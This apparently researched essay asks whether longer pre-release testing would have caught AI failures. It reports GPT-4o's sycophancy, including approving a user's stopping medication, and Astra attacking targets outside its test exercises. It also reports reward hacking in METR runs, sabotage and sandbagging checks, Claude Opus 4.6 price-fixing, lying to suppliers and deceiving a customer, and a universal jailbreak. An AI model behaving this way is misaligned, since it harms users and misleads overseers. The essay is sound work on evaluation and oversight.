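# Would longer testing before release have caught the AI behaviours found later?

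## How models are tested before release and what it takes to catch a failure

Pre-release testing is the set of checks that an AI developer runs on a model, sometimes with outside help, before the public can use it. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions, write code and, increasingly, work as agents that act on computer systems through software tools. Users and researchers still find misbehaviour after release. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered people and fed their anger and doubts.

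Longer testing may sometimes have caught a failure before release, but failures can also get through for reasons that extra weeks would not fix. Telling these cases apart requires some idea of what the tests are and where they can miss a failure.

### The usual steps

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after that update, describes the checks that a new ChatGPT model went through at the time. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.) Engineers tested many small training changes separately, merged them into one candidate, and put it through the steps below.

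OpenAI first ran automated evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts or tasks with a scoring rule. These covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Evaluations are good for comparing two versions of a model because both face identical prompts. They cannot reveal a failure that nobody wrote a prompt for, and in spring 2025 OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. A model can also score well and still behave badly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models.

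OpenAI covers some of that gap with hands-on testing by its own experts, which it informally calls "vibe checks". Experienced model designers talk with the candidate model and judge whether it responds as it should. They can notice a change of tone that no score measures. But their judgments are impressions from a small number of people with their own habits of use, and these are hard to weigh against good test scores. Some of these testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway.

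Safety evaluations matter more because a bad result can stop a release. In 2025 most of them tested for harm a malicious user might do with the model's help, and OpenAI also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The most advanced models underwent further tests for dangerous abilities, including carrying out cyberattacks and making biological weapons. OpenAI also measured false statements and deception, but mainly to track progress from one model to the next, so a tester could have measured these behaviours precisely without the result delaying a release.

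In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Unlike a fixed evaluation, a red team can change its approach after each answer. More than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries, speaking 45 languages, worked on GPT-4o over several months before its original launch, according to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they run and which tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low. Red teamers also tend to think like attackers, and someone trying to get weapons recipes from a model learns little about how it treats a lonely person asking for advice.

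The A/B test was the last step in testing and the first time ordinary users tried the model. OpenAI gave the candidate to a small share of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers and their usage with those of other users. This tests the model on real prompts, which no evaluation can fully reproduce, but the measures depend partly on what users like. If users enjoy flattery, a flattering model gets more thumbs up and the failure looks like an improvement.

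Outside evaluators, who do not work for the developer, may run their own tests, review the company's methods, or try the model on real tasks from their own field, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI has given some of them early checkpoints (saved versions of a model at one stage of training), versions with fewer safeguards, and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. OpenAI also reviews and approves what they publish about unreleased models. This level of access is uncommon. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators could only send prompts and read the answers, as any member of the public can.

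### Four conditions for catching a failure

A failure can get past all of these steps and reach the public in more than one way. Four things have to happen for pre-release testing to catch it.

- Presence: the version that testers examine has the failure.
- Elicitation: the tests bring it out.
- Notice: someone recognises it as a failure.
- Response: the finding changes the release, so that the developer fixes the model, delays it or withholds it.

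The chance of catching the failure is then a product:

P(caught) = P(presence) × P(elicitation, given presence) × P(notice, given elicitation) × P(response, given notice)

Each factor is the conditional probability that a step succeeds, given that all earlier steps succeeded. The formula therefore does not require the steps to be independent.

In an invented example, there is a 0.9 chance that the tested version has the flaw, a 0.4 chance that the tests then trigger it, a 0.5 chance that somebody recognises it, and a 0.5 chance that the company acts. Testing that looks passable at every stage would then catch this failure 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.09). The table, also with invented numbers, shows the effect of some improvements.

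| Change | Presence | Elicitation | Notice | Response | Chance of catching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Double elicitation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 18% |
| Make response certain | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 18% |
| Make elicitation certain | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.5% |
| Double elicitation and make response certain | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 36% |

In this example, people overlook half of what the tests show, and the company disregards half of what people report. Doubling the tests' chance of bringing out the flaw would therefore improve the odds of catching it exactly as much as guaranteeing that the company acts on every report, though one may take a great deal of work and the other a change of policy. Even if the tests always brought out the flaw, the chance of catching it would be at most one in four.

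In practice, the factors affect each other. Better elicitation can help reviewers notice a failure and respond to it, because a pattern of fifty odd answers is harder to dismiss than a single one. It can also produce more transcripts than reviewers can read.

Each condition has failed, or come close to failing, in real testing. The presence condition is a problem mainly because testing starts before training ends. GPT-4o's red teamers worked on snapshots from different stages of training. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, acknowledges that outsiders may need a near-identical version of the model to repeat a developer's test, and that this is often difficult to arrange.

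OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its published report on the model's tests and known failures, describes two sets of tests that elicited different behaviour from the same model. OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking exercises and planted two vulnerable services nearby that were not part of the task. Astra never attacked them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran Astra through simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident, and in 60 of 499 runs Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be a simulation, and the institute does not yet know how far that affected its actions. Still, OpenAI's test alone would have given a different picture of the model, and OpenAI cautions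 that the absence of attacks in its test is limited evidence about other tasks.

Testers can miss a failure even when the logs contain evidence of it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimates how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete with a given reliability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's raw success rate suggested it could complete tasks of roughly 13 hours. People then reviewed the runs and found that some of those the automatic score had counted as successes were reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded instead of doing the task. Without those runs, the estimate dropped to about 6 hours.

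Of the conditions for catching a failure, response is the one a company can change by deciding to. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B figures look good. By September 2026 it had gone further with Astra, which had to pass alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model keeps to its developer's intentions) before the company's own staff could use it. Internal use was then restricted for a period before the model became more widely available as a coding agent.

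### What "longer testing" can mean

The phrase runs together at least four remedies, which cost different things and act on different conditions.

Calendar time is the number of days between finishing a candidate model and releasing it. It matters for work that people have to do in sequence. A red teamer thinks about why an attack failed, then tries another. Reviewers read, raise objections and wait for answers. OpenAI reports that when outside experts examined its methods for testing the freely downloadable model gpt-oss, the exchange took several weeks and changed the final experiments. Extra time doesn't help if the planned tests are over and nobody starts new ones.

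Running more trials produces more outputs to examine, but it doesn't necessarily take more days. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) give a rule for when to stop testing. After each new output, their method computes an upper limit on the probability that the next one will contain a kind of failure not seen before, and the developer stops once this limit falls below a chosen threshold. The rule is based on sampled outputs, and a developer with enough computers might collect in a night what would take a small outside group months.

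The basic version of the rule assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as real use, and that someone can tell correctly whether each output is a failure. (Li and colleagues extend the method to known differences between test and use, and to automatic judges with some checking of their verdicts.) Ten million trials may never bring out the failure if the prompts are wrong, and they won't help if the grader mistakes flattery for friendliness. Even when both assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only how likely a new failure is on the next output, so some failures may remain undiscovered.

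Deeper access lets testers examine more of a model's behaviour. OpenAI says that reading the chain of thought let assessors identify cases of deliberate underperformance or scheming that might not be detectable any other way. For failures like these, an evaluator who can read the reasoning could learn more in a short time than one who sees only final answers could learn in a much longer one. Access can also mean a version without safeguards, internal documents, or the final version instead of an early one, which testers need when a behaviour is absent from the early version. Access also needs to be renewed. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments are one-off snapshots and that companies frequently update their systems without inviting the assessors back.

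A developer can become readier to act on test findings without spending more time on testing. It decides, preferably before the results come in, which findings will stop a release and whose judgement counts. The drawback comes later, when a finding does stop a release. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a model for further tests risks losing customers to a less careful competitor, and the people who have to decide whether a tester's unease is serious are under that same pressure.

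### Claims about what would have been caught

The claim that longer testing would have caught a failure can't be checked directly, because nobody can repeat April 2025 with six more weeks of testing. Evidence can still make the claim more or less believable, and some kinds of evidence are stronger than others.

Records from before the release are the most direct evidence. If they show that a tester saw the behaviour and reported it, then the model already had the behaviour and testing had brought it out, so more testing could have helped only by making the report harder to set aside. If they show that nobody tested for the behaviour, the case is strong for a different kind of test but weak for more of the same.

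Investigators can also apply a method to a model whose failure they already know about. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe doing this at OpenAI. They took past users' conversations, had a newer model write the next reply, and searched the replies for misbehaviour. They report that this search would have exposed "calculator hacking", a new form of reward hacking in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. But people who already know what went wrong can hardly avoid choosing methods and thresholds that find it. The result also doesn't show that the company would have held the model back if a search had flagged the behaviour.

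The same caution applies even more when a developer vouches for its own protections. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that, based on "retrospective testing", it believed its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, an earlier case in which its models had seriously misbehaved. That may well be true, but OpenAI chose and ran the test itself, knowing which result it hoped for.

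Forecasts are harder to bias with hindsight. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the measurements from real use, although they had updated their method after the model came out. Controlled experiments also help, because they change one thing and keep the rest the same. OpenAI reports that in hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. This is good evidence that a small budget can hide an ability, but weaker evidence about misbehaviour. OpenAI says more work is needed on how the test setup affects evaluations of misbehaviour.

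The known cases are also a biased sample. A failure that testers caught and engineers fixed may get one line in a system card, or no mention at all, while a failure that testers missed makes the news. We can learn a good deal from well-known cases about how failures get past testing, but we cannot use them to estimate what share of all failures do.

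## How long outside testers get and what extra time has found

Developers often publish what outside testers found without saying how long the testers had. The available figures for recent models are usually between a few days and three weeks.

### Documented access periods

The table below starts from miclchen's list, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The list quotes a system card or an evaluator's report for nearly every figure, but miclchen compiled it with the help of an AI model and checked only some entries by hand. Three of the figures match the original sources: 3 working days in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, two weeks in METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and four weeks of access before release in METR's report on GPT-5. The list leaves out every model whose developer did not publish a testing period, so it may not represent the industry.

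| Model and release | Outside testers | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Experts recruited by OpenAI | Not stated; recruiting began about 7 months before release |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Google DeepMind's outside groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's red teamers | About 2.5 months, inferred from the dates |
| o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 12 days and 6 days |
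| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; access began four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | At most 7 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
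| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated in METR's report |

METR (2026) lists the kinds of access OpenAI provided for GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final checkpoint and the raw chain of thought, but gives no dates. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations up to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, also without access periods.

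The two figures for o3 would agree if OpenAI was counting working days, since fifteen of those make three weeks.

The early and late rows of the table count different things, so they don't show that testing time fell from months to days. The GPT-4 and GPT-4o rows cover whole red-teaming programmes, in which many people tried successive versions of a model. GPT-4o's programme carried on for about six weeks after the release. Most later rows cover one organisation running tests that it had largely prepared in advance. METR's time has gone up and down, from six days with o1-preview to three weeks with GPT-5 and then two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK institute did get less time with Claude Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, which came out less than three months earlier.

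Testers with months of access may still do very little testing. OpenAI invited Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, and other experts to try GPT-4 before its release. Kahn told Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...*, that she spent about 10 hours directly testing the model. Testers who get access seven days before a launch may have even less time than that suggests, because they may need some of those days to set up or have staff busy elsewhere. Anthropic described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice", according to miclchen.

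### What a short period rules out

Outside testers first connect a new agent model to a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and feeds the results back to it. They then run their tasks, read the transcripts, look for tasks that broke or that the model cheated on, repeat some runs and write up the results.

METR had a nominal two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but its dated account shows that this yielded at most one week of data on the final version. OpenAI provided an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it told METR to treat the second checkpoint as final. The next day it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint's results and that METR should ideally run its tests again. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published on 19 November. All the published results date from after the warning, except those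 that clearly concern the early checkpoint.

That left limited room for work on scaffolding. METR tried OpenAI's own scaffold and a simple one that automatically condenses the model's working history, to see whether either would make the model look more capable. Both seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, but METR had to run them on a different set of tasks and did not complete an exact comparison. Its engineers had also spent far less effort refining the simple one. METR judged that a better scaffold was unlikely to change its conclusions much. That remaining uncertainty is acceptable for a model further from having dangerous abilities, but with a model close to having them, testers could miss those abilities because they hadn't tried the right scaffold.

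Reading transcripts also takes time, though software can speed it up. METR had another AI model search 385 runs for signs of reward hacking. It flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of them. When METR counted those 14 as failures, its estimate of the length of task that the tested model could complete half the time fell from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. People also read through failed runs of an early checkpoint and identified 7 faulty tasks. Leaving those tasks out raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Each change was about 28%, which was within METR's margin of error, and neither altered its view of the risk.

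The check for deliberate underperformance was more limited. METR examined 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning and found no sign that the model had considered holding back, but the sample was too small for METR to draw a confident conclusion. It said it hoped to cover all its main test runs in future.

How METR counted cheating mattered far more with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's estimate of task length was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Two more weeks with the same tasks would probably have produced more cheating and the same uncertainty. METR would have needed tasks designed to be harder to cheat on.

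When time is short, evaluators probably drop new test design first. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. In that time they can use ordinary prompting, standard red-teaming methods and public benchmarks, but they usually cannot invent a method, adapt an old one to the new model, build a special scaffold or repeat tests that went wrong.

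The UK AI Security Institute's three days with Claude Opus 4.6 fit this description. The institute concentrated on whether the model would sabotage AI safety research when working inside an AI company, and saw no case of it. In Anthropic's system card, the institute cautions that it tried only a limited number of sabotage scenarios and did not look at any other route to harm. More days would have helped with both. The institute also warns that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when highly confident that nobody would catch it. More runs could help reveal rare sabotage if the scenarios were right, but a month of tests might be no better than three days at catching a model that waits for a safe moment.

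Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and hidden aims, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. This is the clearest documented case of a lack of time preventing a test.

An evaluator with the money and staff can design some tests before it gets access to a new model. METR starts each evaluation with a set of 170 tasks, and has timed human contractors on most of them. In November 2025 it had very few tasks that would take a person more than 20 hours and was still building others. Short access is the biggest problem when a model behaves in an unforeseeable way that no existing test covers.

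### Evidence that more time finds more

The best-known claim that longer testing uncovers problems comes from a Financial Times report of April 2025. OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its newest models, according to eight people familiar with the matter whom the newspaper cited, as described in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4's testers had had up to six months. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* relays one person's account that the GPT-4 tests, of which the person had knowledge, revealed dangerous capabilities two months in. A person then testing o3 called the shorter schedule "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025).

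OpenAI disagreed. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI also said that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the models it released.

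The two-month claim deserves some weight, since a person involved in testing would be in a position to know. But the source is anonymous, and the claim as reported does not identify the capabilities or explain the delay. Testers may have needed two months to learn how to draw the capabilities out, which would support longer testing. Or an expert in the right field may have started only in the second month, in which case a broader team on the first day would have done as well. The version under test may also have changed in the meantime. GPT-4 was also a new kind of model for its testers, whom OpenAI had recruited to explore it by hand. Evaluators today start with test sets that did not exist in 2022. Heidecke's colleagues have a point about automation, but it applies only to dangers that somebody has already thought to automate a test for.

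The report of only days for o3 and METR's three weeks with the same model can both be true if different testers received different amounts of time. Something similar seems to have happened with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's outside red teamers had about two and a half months before launch, but Windows Central recounts an earlier report that the company's own safety team had little time for its tests and that invitations to the launch party went out before the tests began.

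There is also good evidence that testers can find serious problems quickly. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A universal jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets round a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Outside testers also caught o3's invented actions before release.

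Andon Labs came across misconduct in Claude Opus 4.6 while testing how well the model could run a simulated vending-machine business. According to Anthropic's system card, the model agreed prices with competitors, lied to suppliers, and told a customer that a refund was coming while deciding not to send it. The instructions had told the model to do whatever it took to maximise profits, and Anthropic suspects that this wording played a part. A month of asking the model questions about refunds might never have revealed this behaviour.

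These cases suggest that the first days of testing find a lot when the failure is common and the testers choose the right task. The GPT-5.5 case suggests that extra time could also be used to check fixes. The institute found the jailbreak in six hours, but confirming the fix would have taken a second round of testing. After the institute reported the jailbreak, OpenAI changed its safeguards and said that the launch version had blocked every serious cyber jailbreak its own outside red teamers had verified. The institute could not properly test that final version. Transformer does not say that a lack of time was the reason, and a fault in the setup or a late change could have had the same effect.

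None of this is a controlled comparison. To measure what time adds, a developer would have to keep one team on the same model, with the same tools and staff, for, say, eight weeks, and record what it had found by the end of each week. That would cost little compared with training the model. It would show whether discoveries taper off after ten days or continue, and for which kinds of failure.

### The recommendation of 20 business days

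Two documents from 2025 say how long testers should have, and both give 20 business days, or about four weeks. The first is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that companies can sign to show that they follow the EU's AI law. In the passage that miclchen quotes, the code calls at least 20 business days "appropriate" for most of the serious risks it covers and most methods of evaluation. Charnock and colleagues also use "appropriate" in one place, but elsewhere they say that the code "requires" the period. The quoted wording is weaker than "requires", and "most" lets a company argue that its case is an exception.

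The other document is AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It says that evaluators often need at least 20 business days to complete all the stages of assessing a substantially new system. A small update to an existing model would presumably take less time.

Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators with more time could build tests for the particular model, debug and rerun them, and take enough samples for meaningful statistics. They expect this to reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. Their argument assumes that staffing stays the same, so that a longer period brings more hours of expert work. Much of the benefit disappears if a small team spreads the same hours over four weeks. The argument is based on current practice and earlier research, not on an experiment comparing four weeks with one. Twenty days is a sensible estimate of how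 long the work takes, but it is not a measured threshold at which testing becomes reliable.

Few entries in the table come near the recommended period. Among METR's evaluations, GPT-5's comes closest. There were 20 weekdays between METR's first access on 10 July 2025 and the day before release, although the evaluation took only three weeks of that time. SecureBio's dates for GPT-5.5 cover six weekdays. The UK institute had three days with Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the recommended period.

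Longer testing periods require more of the developer's staff time to support the testers, and they may delay the release. Charnock and colleagues add that a model can change a good deal in 20 business days, so testers who start earlier may examine a different version from the one the public gets. Freezing the model for the whole period would prevent this, but it would place a greater burden on the developer.

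Frequent releases make a frozen period even more of a burden. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, complains in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* that even Anthropic now releases models a month or two apart and gives outside testers only days, which he considers too little. At that pace, a frozen period of 20 business days would take up about half to all of the time between releases, and outside teams would rarely finish with one model before the next arrived. A developer could reserve the full period for models that are a large step up, which is consistent with AEF-1's reference to substantially new systems. But it would have to decide how large the step is before anyone outside had tested the model.

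### Deadlines in drug approval

Medicine has a longer record of safety decisions made under deadlines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has target dates for deciding on new drugs, and many approvals come shortly before them. In a 2008 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs that it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to leave the market later for safety reasons or to receive a severe new warning.

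FDA staff objected in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's own analysis did not support the finding. The researchers corrected their data and replied that the link between late approvals and safety problems remained. Few drugs leave the market for safety reasons, so moving a handful of cases between groups can change the result substantially. The study is also observational. Drugs that reach the deadline may be harder cases, and they might have had more problems even if the FDA had taken another six months.

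The comparison with AI is useful mainly for the stage when evidence is reviewed. A drug's maker has usually finished years of trials by the time the drug reaches the FDA, so the deadline limits the time for assessing the results and making a decision but doesn't shorten the trials.

AI developers leave themselves little time to act on what outside testers find. METR finished its work on o1-preview on 9 September 2024, and OpenAI released the model on 12 September. METR had one of the longest documented access periods in the table for GPT-5, but it shared preliminary results on 1 August 2025, six days before the release. Unlike the FDA's reviewers, an AI company sets its own deadline and can move it. But if the launch date stays fixed and the testers spend every extra day testing, longer access won't give the company more time to act on their findings.

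## GPT-4o's flattery: testers' doubts and the decision to launch

OpenAI launched the April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite doubts among its own testers. OpenAI and several of its employees have since described what the tests showed, so we can ask fairly precisely what longer testing would have added.

### The release and the rollback

OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions for every conversation, to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the earlier version overnight, and paying users were due to get it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT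 model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

Some of the flattery was silly. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". This example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Other answers were more worrying. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to tell a user it was "proud" of them for deciding to come off their medication. OpenAI said the model had urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

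OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, that was also sycophantic. On the Sunday, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A model with some of the same problem had therefore passed the release process a month earlier, which makes the April update look less unusual.

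### Why the update flattered people

In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model writes answers to prompts and several reward signals score them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and the developer sets the weight of each.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past chats and newer data. One added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

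An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal for user approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. Approval starts with no weight, and two separate changes each move a fifth of the total weight to it from the main signal. With either change alone, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. With both, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

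Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more bluntly that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI itself leaves more room for other causes. It says, for instance, that memory worsened the sycophancy in some cases, though it has no evidence of a general effect.

OpenAI tested the same combined model that it released to the public, so testers could have found the flattery before launch. If the combination of changes caused it, OpenAI could have tested each change separately for months and still found nothing wrong.

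### What each test showed

Engineers had trained many candidate versions in slightly different ways, then narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. The evaluations of behaviour generally looked good too, but none covered sycophancy. Yet OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Researchers at the company were also studying related problems, such as a model mirroring its user, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

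The remaining candidates went into A/B tests. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the answers of one candidate, known as HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day. At this stage OpenAI was also using the tests to choose between candidates. If the candidates differed in how much they flattered people, and people liked flattery, choosing the most popular one would tend to favour the most flattering.

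Accounts differ about what the hands-on testers noticed. OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing. Some expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also told the Times that the team had said HH felt off. But the newspaper adds that the team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and three employees said the team created an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

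Both accounts may be true if people discussed sycophancy among themselves but the formal findings never used that term. What would have helped depends on which account is right about the testing. According to OpenAI, the testers had noticed a symptom and needed help identifying it, while on the employees' account they had already identified the problem and the company went ahead regardless.

OpenAI acknowledges that it considered whether to hold back the update because of some testers' subjective impressions, despite good evaluations and A/B results. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

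### A longer A/B test

With more time, OpenAI could have collected more ratings and estimated more precisely how much people liked HH. That would have helped if the good result had been a fluke. But if people do like being flattered, more ratings would only have increased OpenAI's confidence in the wrong conclusion.

Suppose flattery raises the share of thumbs-up ratings by 2 percentage points and worse advice lowers it by 1, so the new model's true advantage is 1 point. With 10,000 ratings for each model, about half of them thumbs-up, the margin of error is about 1.4 points, and a cautious analyst would call the result inconclusive. With a million ratings for each, the margin falls to about 0.14 points, and the flattering model would clearly have the higher share of thumbs-up.

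A longer test could still have worked if people tire of flattery. OpenAI's first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, suggests they might, since it said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The best evidence suggests they don't, at least over three weeks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to have no chatbot. People with the sycophantic one consistently found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. Their sense that the chatbot understood them grew over the three weeks, and faster than in the neutral group. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried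 all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. After just one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. They also liked the chatbot, and Fortune (2026) reports that 13% more of them were likely to use it again than the non-sycophantic one. A company that looked only at return visits would have counted that as success.

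*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. About 1,500 Americans talked through economic decisions with either an ordinary chatbot, which was already sycophantic, or one instructed to be more so. Those given the more sycophantic version found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although that last difference could easily be chance. The study is closer to OpenAI's situation in one way, since HH was also compared with a sycophantic model. But the conversations lasted no more than four minutes and covered subjects such as savings and lotteries, where people may want information more than comfort. Users also preferred HH in OpenAI's own A/B test.

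A longer A/B test with the same metrics would therefore probably not have stopped the launch, but asking people different questions might have. Over the same three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic group became less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), which a count of thumbs-up ratings would not have revealed. The wording of the question can also matter. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people preferred the original models' answers when asked for their immediate preference. When the question also asked them to consider self-discovery, they chose the retrained models' answers more often than before, though not clearly more than half the time.

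### A sycophancy evaluation

OpenAI could have used an existing test for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes two early efforts. Perez and colleagues generated tests automatically and found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Sharma and colleagues then tested whether five AI assistants matched their answers to users' views, gave way to users on facts or copied users' mistakes.

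Such tests need not take long. Conlon and Schwardmann compared more than 100 models using 60 opening messages each. OpenAI's later evaluation also shows that a fixed set of messages can distinguish between versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model, where lower is better.

But a sycophancy score in April would have exposed HH only if the test measured the kind of sycophancy HH showed. A model can correct a user who is wrong about the capital of Australia and still tell people that their anger is justified. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, note that two tests have ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which mostly measures agreement about facts, and the least on ELEPHANT,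 which measures whether a model protects a user's self-image when criticism would be fair. HH's failure was closer to what ELEPHANT measures.

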